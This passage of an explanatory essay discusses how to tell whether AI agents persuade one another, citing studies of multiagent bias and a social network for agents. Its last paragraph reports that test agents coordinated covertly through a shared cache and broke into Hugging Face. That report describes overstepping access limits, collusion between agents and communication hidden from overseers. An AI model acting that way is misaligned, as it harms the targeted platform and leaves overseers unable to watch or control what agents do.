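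Agents can also change their opinions when they already agree and nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello counted how many agents did so during a conversation, and how often a second agent followed the first. A high rate of following could mean that the first agent persuaded the second, or just that both share their model's bias. Replacing the first agent's messages with ones that hold the original position would help distinguish the two explanations.

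### Agents in the open

Real deployments lack most of the controls that make these experiments informative. Seckin and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an example of agents interacting at scale, often with little human oversight. An outside observer can read the posts and count the replies. To show that a post persuaded an agent, the observer would also have to know whether the agent had read it, what position it held beforehand and whether its owner had told it what to say.

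Laurmaa (2026) describes in *Peer pressure works on AI agents* how, in July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing turned a shared software cache into a message board and coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR published an investigation in August. Coordination alone doesn't prove persuasion, because agents that already share a goal can act together without persuading one another.
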